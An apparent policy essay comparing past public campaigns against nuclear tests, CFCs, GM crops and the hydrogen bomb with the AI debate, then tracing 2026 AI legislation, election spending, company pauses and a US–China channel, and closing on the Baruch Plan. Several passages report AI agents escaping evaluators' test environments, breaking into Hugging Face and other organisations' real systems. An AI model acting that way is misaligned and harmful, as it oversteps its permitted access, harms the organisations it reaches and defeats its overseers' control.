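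On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll that was two and a half times as powerful as its designers expected. Fallout covered a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one of its 23 crew died that September. More than 30 million people in Japan signed petitions against the bomb. In 1958 volunteers in St Louis began collecting children's milk teeth, in which scientists found rising levels of strontium-90, a radioactive substance that the body stores in bones and teeth as it does calcium. Tens of thousands of American women demonstrated against testing in November 1961.

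The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961 and the United States followed. In August 1963 the three countries signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It still allowed underground tests, and the United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. France and China refused to sign and continued testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

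Fear of fallout explains much about the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned the atmospheric tests that put strontium into milk and allowed most underground ones. Even without that fear, the difficulty of verification would have led negotiators to the same terms. Other countries could detect an atmospheric explosion from far away, whereas an underground one could pass for an earthquake, and Washington and Moscow couldn't agree on how many inspections to allow. Protesters had made testing a political problem years earlier, but Kennedy and Khrushchev chose when to act, and their timing owes more to the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which frightened them as much as anyone. Kennedy also shaped public opinion by encouraging a citizens' committee to campaign for the treaty before the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

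### The nuclear freeze

In 1980 the American researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that both superpowers stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Up to a million people demonstrated in New York on 12 June 1982. That year voters backed a freeze in nine of the ten states that held a referendum on it. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution in May 1983. The freeze never happened, but in December 1987 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres.

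Lawrence Wittner, a historian of the disarmament movement, gives protesters much of the credit for the turn to arms control. Reagan's former national security adviser Robert McFarlane told Wittner that the White House had seen the nuclear freeze campaign as a threat to Reagan's re-election. In *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998), the political scientist Jeffrey Knopf makes the more limited claim that activism pushed American governments towards negotiations by influencing voters, Congress and disputes within the bureaucracy. This is easier to defend, since public pressure can lead a government to negotiate even if no agreement follows.

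Other scholars credit the leaders. Reagan privately hated nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev, who took power in March 1985, wanted to spend less on them. By then the freeze campaign had faded, and Reagan had won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported the freeze.

The dates suggest that both sides are partly right. In November 1981, a month after huge demonstrations in Western Europe, Reagan offered to cancel a planned deployment of new American missiles there if Moscow scrapped its own. Some of his officials liked the offer because they expected Moscow to refuse. It did, and the missiles arrived in late 1983 despite even larger protests. Protest helped bring about the offer, but the treaty depended on a new Soviet leader, Gorbachev, who accepted much the same bargain in 1987.

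The movement may also have had an unwanted effect. Reagan's plan for a missile shield, announced in March 1983, gave people afraid of nuclear war an alternative to a freeze, and it became a major obstacle in later arms talks.

### Spray cans and the ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Many Americans stopped buying aerosols, and manufacturers had begun switching to pumps and other propellants before the US government banned most CFC aerosols in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The Montreal Protocol of September 1987 committed its members to halving their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments required a phase-out, and every country has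 since joined the protocol.

Pressure from shoppers contributed more to the ban on CFC aerosols than to the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that suited the industry more than it first seemed to. DuPont, the American company that made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, expected its own government to regulate them and preferred rules that would also bind its European competitors. It could hope to profit from substitutes, and CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue. Countries also had reasons to join, because the treaty restricted trade in CFCs with those that stayed out, and a fund set up in 1990 paid poorer members to switch to substitutes.

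Still, the earlier public reaction mattered indirectly, because it had produced an American law that gave American companies a reason to want an international one. British and French consumers had been less worried, and their governments resisted strict limits for longer.

### Modified crops in Europe

American ships brought the first big cargoes of genetically modified soya to Europe in late 1996. Earlier that year the British government had admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to people, after years of insisting that beef was safe. Europeans had little reason to trust officials who vouched for a new kind of food. Greenpeace and other groups campaigned against it, activists tore up trial fields, and by 1999 the big British supermarkets were removing modified ingredients from their own-brand products.

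Between late 1998 and 2004, the European Union approved no new genetically modified crops. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which found in 2006 that the delay had broken trade rules. By then the EU had introduced strict labelling and tracing requirements. A 2015 law let each member country ban the cultivation of crops the EU had approved, and most used it. European farmers still grow very little genetically modified food.

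This is the clearest success for public pressure among the five cases, and it came without proof that the crops harmed health. Supermarkets competing to look trustworthy helped the campaign, as did European farmers and seed companies, which had less to gain from the technology than their American rivals. The campaign changed what Europeans grew but did little to slow the technology elsewhere. Farmers in the Americas planted modified crops on a vast scale, and Europe kept importing tens of millions of tonnes of soya a year, much of it modified, to feed its animals.

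### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, three years after the Baruch Plan for international control had stalled. American officials then had to decide whether to rush to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times more powerful than an atomic bomb. In October, a committee of scientists under J. Robert Oppenheimer unanimously advised against it. Most members wanted an unconditional promise never to build one. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted to ask other countries to make the same promise, and thought the United States could detect a test that broke it.

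Almost nobody outside the government took part in the debate over whether the United States should build a hydrogen bomb. A senator revealed the debate on television in November 1949, and newspapers reported it, but the scientists' arguments stayed secret. On 31 January 1950, President Truman met with his advisers for about seven minutes, asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, and ordered the work to continue. The United States tested a full-scale device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested its own in November 1955.

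The physicist Herbert York, who had run a weapons laboratory, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that waiting to develop the hydrogen bomb would have posed little risk to the United States, because it already had very large atomic bombs. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, thought American restraint would have failed. He wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen it as a trick or weakness. Both could be right, because York was judging the risk of waiting and Sakharov the chance that Moscow would reciprocate.

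The result might well have been the same if the debate had been open instead of secret. Pollsters found that large majorities of Americans favoured building the bomb once they knew about it. But many of them had probably never heard the case against it, so their answers don't show what a long, informed debate would have produced.

### How does AI compare?

| | Visible harm | Producers | Substitute | Ease of checking | Military value |
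|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Atmospheric tests** | Fallout in milk and teeth | Four states | Underground tests | Easy from abroad | High |
| **Nuclear freeze** | None yet, but easy to picture | Mainly two states | Existing weapons | Mixed | Very high |
| **CFCs** | Forecasts, then the ozone hole | A few chemical companies | Found within years | Fairly easy | Low |
| **Modified crops** | None proven | A few seed companies | Ordinary crops | Easy | None |
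| **Hydrogen bomb** | None before the decision | Two states | Large atomic bombs | Tests detectable | Very high |
| **Advanced AI** | Some incidents; the worst is hypothetical | A few companies, mostly in two countries | Narrower AI, for some uses | Chips easier than research | High |

Public pressure achieved the most where the military had little to lose and people could buy alternatives. The nuclear test ban fits this pattern better than it seems to, because countries could keep testing underground. AI resembles the hydrogen bomb in military value, which makes a ban harder to achieve. But AI has few producers, as the CFC industry did, which is more encouraging.

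Visible harm seems to matter less to public opposition than campaigners often assume. Europeans rejected genetically modified food without seeing it cause harm, because they distrusted the people who told them it was safe. Americans who trust neither party on AI may likewise oppose it without seeing a disaster. The July attack on Hugging Face alarmed experts, but few people felt its effects, whereas people living near new data centres can see the effect on their electricity bills.

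Advanced AI has no equally clear substitute. A refrigerator works without CFCs, and a shopper can pick another tin of tomatoes. But the same AI model may write a customer's software and help build its own successor, so a boycott or a ban would take away something people want. Narrower systems could serve some of those uses, but nobody knows how many. The companies would also fight harder than DuPont did, because DuPont stood to lose only 2% of its revenue, while a halt to frontier development would threaten most of what investors in OpenAI or Anthropic have paid for.

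Timing is another difference. The test ban came 18 years after the first nuclear explosion, and the Montreal Protocol came after the ozone layer had begun to thin, but both still did a lot of good. If superintelligence escaped control, it might be too late to act. Campaigners would have to win before the harm appeared, as opponents of modified crops did, but they would face governments that care far more about the outcome.

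Campaigners against nuclear weapons also had an advantage that AI's critics lack, because everybody accepted that the bomb worked and knew what it would do to a city. By contrast, the president who would have to sign an agreement on superintelligence calls the danger a hoax.

### The campaigns that nobody remembers

People who think a slowdown is possible often list technologies that the world has held back. Grace's list includes nuclear power, fracking, geoengineering and genetically modified food. Such a list disproves the claim that every valuable technology is inevitable, but it can't show how often restraint works. A list of ten successes would look the same whether campaigners had made 15 attempts, which should give AI's critics hope, or 200, which shouldn't.

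Failures are easy to find if you look for them. At The Hague in 1899, governments promised not to use shells whose only purpose was to spread poison gas, but by 1915 armies were gassing each other in Belgium. Around 1970, many American scientists and senators opposed putting several independently aimed warheads on each missile. The United States deployed them anyway, and the Soviet Union followed within a few years. The five cases above are not a representative sample either, since people still write about them partly because they were important.

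Some of the technologies that were restrained were never very attractive. Grace herself wonders whether biological and chemical weapons "just aren't useful". When President Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969, the United States already had nuclear weapons, and his advisers saw little military need for biological ones. The Soviet Union, however, still found them attractive, and secretly built an enormous programme after signing the 1972 treaty that banned them.

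A technology can also stall when nobody opposes it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but no one made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace tells this story to show that economic forces are weaker than people think. The story also makes it harder to credit protest whenever a technology moves slowly. Public fear held back nuclear power, but so did construction costs.

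A fairer test would list every serious campaign against a new technology in some period before looking at how each one ended. Burstein's advice about sampling policies also applies to protests.

### Delay, safeguards and control

These campaigns won different things, and a win of one kind is weak evidence about the chances of another. Outright delay is the rarest. Europe delayed genetically modified crops by years, but only within Europe. The pause in nuclear testing that began in 1958 lasted less than three years, and the arms race continued during it. The main producers of both technologies kept developing them.

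Changes to safeguards are more common than long halts because a government can accept them without giving up what it values. The test ban moved nuclear tests underground, and European labelling rules let shoppers avoid genetically modified food without banning its sale. Mandatory testing or outside evaluators for frontier AI would be similar changes. Past cases suggest that these are more likely than a long halt, but give less reason to think they would affect when superintelligence arrives.

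Campaigners have occasionally changed who controls a dangerous technology. In late 1945, scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb lobbied against a bill that they feared would leave atomic energy to the army. Congress dropped the bill and in 1946 created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. Three years later the commission's members voted three to two against a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb, but Truman overruled them.

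## What has the debate about AI changed so far?

The campaign over advanced AI has lasted less than four years, counting from the pause letter of March 2023. In that time, California and New York have passed laws on frontier AI, companies have paused training, and the United States and China have agreed to set up an emergency line. It is hard to tell how much of this the debate caused, because AI systems themselves gave people a new reason to worry in the summer of 2026.

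The July attack on Hugging Face was one of several incidents. OpenAI later acknowledged that its models had also got into four other public services. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models left the test environments of outside evaluators and accessed organisations' real systems. Meta admitted that one of its models had hacked another company after a mistake in setting up a test, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026).

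Dates help to separate the effects of these incidents from the effects of debate. Changes made before the incidents must have come from public debate, commercial interest or rivalry. Later changes are harder to judge, since an incident can persuade people to accept a proposal that campaigners wrote years before.

### The Senate's 99–1 vote

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have banned states from enforcing their own AI rules for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban. According to a Politico investigation reported by Ynet (2026), technology companies had used their influence with the Trump administration to promote the ban, and the attempt brought their opponents together.

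Senators felt less strongly than the margin suggests. Ted Cruz, the ban's leading supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it once a compromise had collapsed and he was certain to lose. Marsha Blackburn, who proposed the removal, wanted to protect state laws on children's online safety and on the imitation of musicians' voices. Seventeen Republican governors had objected to losing power to the federal government. Public worry about AI clearly helped, since few senators want to vote against children's safety, but superintelligence was a small part of the argument.

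The states could still lose this power. In December 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws in court and to attach conditions to some federal funding. The White House has since proposed that Congress override state AI laws, according to *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents.

### Laws in California and New York

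In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a much tougher AI bill than the law the state has now. It would have covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, and the state's attorney general could have sued those who didn't. Several large AI companies opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He then asked a group of researchers for advice, and exactly a year after the veto he signed the current law, SB 53.

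California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who warn of serious dangers. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the similar RAISE Act in December 2025, on condition that legislators amend it to bring it closer to SB 53. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

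Both governors signed the bills before the incidents of 2026. Public debate brought the subject to legislators' attention, and the companies' objections shaped what they passed. The big developers had already promised in Seoul to publish safety policies, so California largely made that promise a legal duty. A developer that breaks its own published policy can now face a penalty, which is a real change. But the maximum is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company like Anthropic that raised $81 billion in its stock market debut.

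On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two more laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, which set out a framework for independent audits of AI. Legislators had introduced both bills in early 2025, so the summer's incidents can't have inspired them, but the incidents may have made a veto harder to defend.

State laws have at least outlasted the main federal rule. President Biden's October 2023 executive order required developers to report their largest training runs to the government, but President Trump revoked it 15 months later, which didn't require a vote in Congress.

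### A bill to ban superintelligence

Sanders announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. He was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He introduced it in the Senate as S. 5493 on 23 September, and Casar introduced H.R. 10538 in the House the next day.

The sponsors changed their definition of superintelligence in those three weeks. At first, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defined it as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. That definition might have banned products already on the market. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released its Astra model, which its president, Greg Brockman, said might be powerful enough to count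 as AGI.

By 23 September the sponsors had raised the threshold to AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains", according to the press release reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. A system would also count if it could destroy or disempower humanity. Even this definition would apply well before AI far outperformed the best people at essentially everything.

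The bill would also ban AI with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the ability to deceive people, to modify its own functions or to help someone design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Amodei says today's models can already deceive. Depending on how a court read the deception clause, the permanent ban could apply to current models, regardless of the temporary pause.

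The pause would cover models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that the secretary of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year. Until the department was fully staffed and had written its safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a model, or deploy an unreleased one. Individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Courts could also force a company to dissolve.

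If the pause lasts until the department is fully staffed, a president who wants it to end will have to build the department quickly, even if he dislikes it. Senators who want the pause to last could refuse to confirm anyone the president nominates as secretary.

Sanders' office gave the summer's incidents as the reason for the bill, and they probably explain its timing, but his wish to stop the industry came before them. In March he had introduced a bill to halt data centre construction until Congress passed AI safeguards, and the U.S. Senate (2026) referred that bill to its commerce committee. In June he proposed giving the public half of the largest AI companies, according to Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*.

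The incidents also moved people outside his wing of politics. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that a bipartisan group of ten House members cited escaped AI agents when they asked their leaders in September to speed up pending bills on AI oversight. They did not ask for a ban, and neither did the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but wanted a "more measured approach".

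Both versions of the bill are still in committee and expire when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If the sponsors reintroduce them, 56 Democratic senators would need at least four Republicans to overcome a filibuster, a delaying tactic that takes 60 votes to end. Landes doubts that all the Democrats would vote for 20-year prison sentences. The bill has given campaigners something specific to argue for, but it has not yet placed any requirements on developers.

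### How much did AI groups spend on the midterms?

Most of the money went through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025, supports light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its largest donors include Brockman, his wife, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. A rival network, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and supports stronger safeguards, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

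News reports give very different totals for what AI groups spent, mainly because they count different things:

| Total | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $59.2 million | Direct spending by the two networks up to 26 October, from federal filings |
| $72.3 million | Politico's count of spending by groups for regulation ($44.4 million) and for the industry ($27.9 million) |
| $79 million | AI super PACs' spending on 68 House and Senate seats, counted by Tech Influence Watch |
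| $125 million | What Leading the Future says its network raised in 2025 |
| $200 million | An April headline that added money raised by one network to money pledged by the other |

The lowest total is $59.2 million. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found $50.7 million of it in Federal Election Commission records for the primaries. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent another $7.4 million on the general election and Public First $1.1 million, according to HR NEWS (2026), a newsletter that draws on the same analysis. The total leaves out the last week of the campaign and smaller groups, which probably explains much of the gap between it and the next two figures. A fair estimate of what AI groups spent on candidates is $70 million to $80 million.

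Fundraising totals are a poor measure of how much these groups spend on candidates. HR NEWS points out that Leading the Future's main committee reported raising only $50.3 million of the $125 million directly. The network also includes a nonprofit that can run advertisements about AI without naming its donors. Public First's nonprofit arm raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Anthropic stipulated that its money could not go to elections. The $200 million figure, from Blaze Media's *The divisive issue that could decide the midterms*, is the least reliable, because the same article wrongly says that Leading the Future supported Alex Bores, a New York candidate it was trying to defeat.

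The federal filings also have a gap. Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's findings. A watchdog group says this breaks disclosure rules.

According to Politico's figures, supporters of regulation spent about 61% of the money. One part of the industry outspent another, and each had a commercial interest in the rules it wanted, so the election was not a contest between the industry's money and ordinary voters.

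### Did AI decide any seats?

The networks spent $21.3 million on a single Democratic primary in Manhattan. Public First supported Bores, who had helped write the RAISE Act, and Leading the Future opposed him. He lost in June to Micah Lasher by about four points. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result was not a clear victory for Leading the Future. Lasher also had Governor Hochul's support and $10 million in spending from a group backed by Michael Bloomberg. Bores thinks the attacks on him drew attention to AI, but nobody can tell whether he would have won without them.

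Leading the Future spent $4.8 million, its most on any competitive race, supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. She lost in November to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". However, most Republicans in the closest races lost whichever AI network had backed them, according to a Fortune tally that Stan cites. If AI had decided these races, Republicans backed by Public First should have done better than those backed by Leading the Future. A strong year for Democrats is a simpler explanation for the results.

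The debate about AI does not explain the defeat of Jimmy Gomez, a Los Angeles Democrat. Guardrails Alliance, a group critical of AI, spent more than $1 million against him, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. But Gomez had beaten a fellow Democrat by less than three points in 2022, so his seat was already at some risk before any AI-related campaign spending.

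AI changed what candidates talked about. No Democratic campaign advertisement mentioned data centres between 2020 and 2024, according to Politico's investigation, but 659 did in this election. Possible 2028 presidential candidates have also hurried to publish plans for AI, the Associated Press reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

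The industry's donors became more cautious too. According to Sledge, only 5% of the two networks' direct spending went to contested general-election races. Sledge's sources think the groups had realised how unpopular AI was. Brockman dropped a plan to give Leading the Future another $25 million, and in October Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working. This is some of the better evidence that public hostility affected the companies' political plans. The networks may also have avoided contested races because a lobby that wants allies in Congress has good reason to support likely winners, but that was equally true in the spring, when they spent heavily on close primaries.

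The election result may already have influenced Anthropic's lobbying. In October, Anthropic was promoting a much weaker bill than the tough federal law Amodei proposed four weeks after Democrats won both chambers. He had other reasons to change his mind, including faster progress in AI, but a company that expects a stricter Congress has reason to propose rules it can accept.

### What did the companies do?

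OpenAI's history shows that staff can change a company's course in either direction. In November 2023 its board removed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid. The board was the only body whose job was to put the company's mission ahead of its investors. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days.

Six months later, public criticism led to a smaller change. Vox reported in May 2024 that departing employees risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a promise never to criticise OpenAI. Within days the company said it would not enforce these agreements. The cause is unusually clear because OpenAI had not changed the terms until outsiders read them. The change also let former employees describe what they had seen, which made later debate better informed.

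In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could wipe out humanity. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* includes his warning alongside similar statements from other insiders. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then publicly endorsed the Sanders and Casar bill. Swante Scholz, a DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, said the most likely outcome of the present course was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". These employees drew attention to the bill, but no company is known to have changed its plans because of them.

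The training pauses more likely resulted from the incidents. When Sanders announced his bill on 3 September, his office complained that no company had taken meaningful steps to honour earlier promises to stop if AI became unsafe. Later that month, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, two months after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. No law required the pause. Anthropic had disclosed its six-week delay in its October prospectus, so the delay can't be a response to the midterm results.

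Commercial interest favored the same decision in both cases. A developer whose agents break into other companies can expect lawsuits and worried customers, so a pause may save it money. That makes it hard to credit conscience or campaigners with the decision.

Anthropic's delay is also short compared with how much AI has sped up. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. If so, a year of work has produced nearly 11 months more progress than it would have at the old pace. A six-week delay loses progress that would have taken less than three months at the old pace. The actual loss would be smaller, since researchers can keep working while they wait to train the next model.

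Amodei's September offer to admit embedded evaluators built on three years of argument about outside testing, and the incidents made it urgent. Amodei admits that setting an example for rivals, which he calls a "Race to the Top", works better for a company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Anthropic therefore has both a safety argument and a commercial reason to stay ahead.

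The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, encouraged similar steps across the industry. President Trump had told the UN a week earlier that the United States would encourage superintelligence and "not rein it in", so he probably did not share the campaigners' fears. The accord let him respond to the incidents before an election without asking Congress for a law. It also suited the companies, which could show concern without accepting any legal penalty.

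Companies have become more willing to let outsiders look at their work and to hold back a model for a few weeks, but none has stopped trying to build more capable ones. Anthropic's delay came in November, the same month as its share sale and new flagship models from all three leading American developers.

### A line between Washington and Beijing

After Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the White House announced a regular dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of AI, and a communication channel for incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear what would count as an incident, or what each side would have to tell the other. For example, if an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, the agreement does not appear to oblige Washington to tell Beijing.

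Officials from the two governments had already met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. That November, Xi and President Biden affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included that commitment in its written account of their meeting.

Xi and Trump's understanding of 19 November 2026 is broader, since it requires people to be involved in every military decision made using AI. But it is oral, and known from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's account. It is also unclear what being "involved" requires. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a machine's list of targets is involved, but makes little of the decision herself. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay with people.

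Rivalry and the summer's incidents explain these agreements better than public demand does. Two countries with powerful AI both want to avoid mistaking an accident for an attack, even if neither intends to slow down. Bessent was working on the incident channel with Chinese officials the weekend before the summit. Sanders and Representative Ro Khanna made their appeals to Trump and Xi on 23 September, after those talks. Steinhauser had called for a verifiable deal three weeks earlier, but there is no evidence that he influenced the negotiators.

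Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, said that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Neither agreement limits which AI systems anyone may train. An emergency line could still prevent a war after an accident, and officials who get used to discussing accidents may later find it easier to discuss limits.

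### Votes on data centres

Local voters have won the most definite results. Stan reports that they rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November, while the tracking Landes cites shows about 33 restrictive measures passing out of roughly 45. The counts evidently include different measures. For example, voting down a developer's request rejects a data centre without passing a restriction. Opponents of data centres prevailed on most of the measures in both counts.

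The White House and the companies responded to voters' complaints about bills and infrastructure. Under the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, companies made voluntary commitments on power supply, infrastructure costs and investment in local communities. The pledge may lower electricity bills for families near new data centres, but it contains no binding safety rules for the AI models that run in them.

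Sanders's March bill would let data centre construction resume only once AI safeguards were in place, in an attempt to make people angry about noise allies of people afraid of extinction. The coalition might work, but it could break up if companies paid the neighbours enough to satisfy them. Nobody has yet traced a delayed or smaller training run to one of these votes.

### Changes and their likely causes

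| Change | Date | Binding? | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order on reporting large training runs | October 2023 | Yes, until Trump revoked it in January 2025 | Public and expert debate |
| OpenAI drops its threat to ex-employees' shares | May 2024 | No | Press reports and public criticism |
| Senate rejects a ban on state AI laws | July 2025 | Yes, in that it left state laws in force | Children's safety and states' rights; little to do with superintelligence |
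| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | Yes, with modest penalties | Public debate, weakened by company opposition |
| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | Yes, from January 2027 | Public debate and California's example |
| California's laws on AI audits | September 2026 | Yes, as a framework for auditing | Earlier state debate, perhaps helped by the incidents |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | September 2026 | No, still in committee | Existing campaigns, with the incidents setting the date |
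| US–China dialogue and incident channel | September 2026 | No | Rivalry and the incidents |
| White House accord | September 2026 | No | The incidents, and a shared wish to avoid a law |
| OpenAI and Anthropic pause or delay training | September and November 2026 | No | Mainly the incidents, with some commercial interest |
| Anthropic admits embedded evaluators | October 2026 | No | The incidents, building on years of debate |
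| AI donors avoid contested races | Autumn 2026 | No | Public hostility to AI and data centres |
| Local limits on data centres | November 2026 | Yes, locally | Bills, noise and infrastructure |
| US–China understanding on military decisions | November 2026 | No, and unwritten | Fear of accidents between military rivals |

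## What happened when states tried to share powerful technology?

Truman's government offered to hand the most dangerous parts of nuclear technology to an international body. The offer failed, and less than four years after it was made, Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb. States did later share civilian reactors, communications satellites and particle accelerators, with very different results. People who want cooperating states to share advanced AI now cite all four cases as models or warnings.

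### The plan to own every uranium mine

In January 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants how the world could control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, chaired the group, and J. Robert Oppenheimer taught the others the physics. They first tried to design an inspection system but gave up.

*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, explains why inspection alone would not work. A country makes reactor fuel and bomb material in much the same way, so inspectors would have to judge its intentions. A single uranium separation plant would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to question staff of every rank. Few good scientists would want such a dreary job, and inspectors could not look for a factory that worked on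 a principle unknown to them.

The consultants proposed international ownership instead. An Atomic Development Authority under the UN would control the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines, refineries and production plants, and do all research on atomic explosives. Countries could still operate small research reactors, make medical isotopes and eventually generate power, using material leased from the Authority. This would make inspection much simpler, because any uranium mine not run by the Authority would be a violation, whatever its owner said it was for. The plan also relied on the fact that uranium was the only natural material that could sustain a chain reaction.

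The Authority could not have defended its plants against their host countries, so it would have spread them around the world. If one country seized the plants on its soil, others could seize theirs, and no country would gain a decisive lead. Members would have had warning of a nuclear war, perhaps a year, but no guarantee against one.

The State Department published the report on 28 March 1946 as a basis for public discussion, and people soon questioned its reliance on "denatured" material, treated so that nobody could readily make a bomb from it. Within two weeks General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, had called scientists together to review the idea, according to the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). The doubts were justified, because the kind of denaturing the plan assumed is not technically possible, according to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International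 Control of Powerful Technology* (2021).

### Who disarms first?

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American plan at the UN. Baruch kept the Authority but gave private industry a larger role and added punishments for violations. Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto a penalty. In his speech of 14 June, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch said that "there must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". Under his plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the system of control was working.

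Five days later, Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order. All countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. Each government would punish violators under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would remain. In August he said that no inspection could guarantee peace, according to a press report from the time in Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control*.

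Either plan would have exposed one side first. Baruch wanted an early survey of uranium, which would have shown the Americans what uranium the Soviet Union had while the United States still held all the bombs. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, compared this to asking a card player to show both his cards before his opponent decides whether to keep playing. Under Gromyko's plan, the Americans would have scrapped their bombs with no reliable way to learn whether Stalin was building his own.

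Soviet officials softened their position slightly. A scientific adviser warned Moscow that it appeared to oppose verification altogether, and in November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* includes the cables that record this. On 30 December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission adopted a report based on Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had no effect because of the Soviet veto in the Security Council.

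### Could any version have worked?

Baruch could have dropped his attack on the veto and lost little. Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond however they liked, including by war, and no UN vote would stop them. Dropping the attack would have deprived Gromyko of his best public argument. But Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, and there is no sign in the cables that he would have let foreigners run Soviet uranium mines.

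Gromyko's plan might have produced a signed treaty. The United States had only about seven bombs at the end of 1946 and could easily have destroyed them in three months. But it would then have had to trust the Soviet Union, a closed country where it had few ways to discover a secret factory.

Approaching the Soviet Union earlier might have done more good. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt to tell the Soviets about the bomb before anyone used it. Telling them might have made Stalin less suspicious, but he would still have wanted a bomb of his own.

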